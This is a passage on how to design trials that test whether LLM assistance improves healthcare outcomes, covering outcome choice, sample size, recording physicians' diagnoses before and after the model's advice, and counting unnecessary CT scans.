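To show that patients benefit, a trial needs an outcome that better wording in the notes cannot improve. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared health workers' decisions with those of on-site physicians and with laboratory tests. On average, assistance did not significantly improve agreement with the physicians, detection of the tested conditions or the physicians' ratings of care. Academic physicians who later reviewed a selected sample did see signs of better care for long-term risks, so a study with only that review would have reached a more favorable conclusion.

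The trial also has to be large enough. Agweyu and colleagues planned theirs to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent. They would have needed about 50,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1.6 percent. They estimated that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000. A trial in sicker patients could be smaller because more of them would have a bad outcome.

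Researchers should record the physician's diagnosis before and after the model's advice, along with the model's answer. They could then count how often physicians accepted a useful correction, ignored one, or changed their diagnosis for the worse, and find out whether to improve the model or the way physicians use it. If one group gets coaching or extra time, the other should get the same, unless the purpose is to test the model and that support together.

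For patients like Mrs. Doyle, a trial could count the clots that physicians missed at the first visit and the hours until treatment began. It would also have to count CT scans in people without a clot, because a tool could reduce missed clots just by prompting physicians to order more scans.
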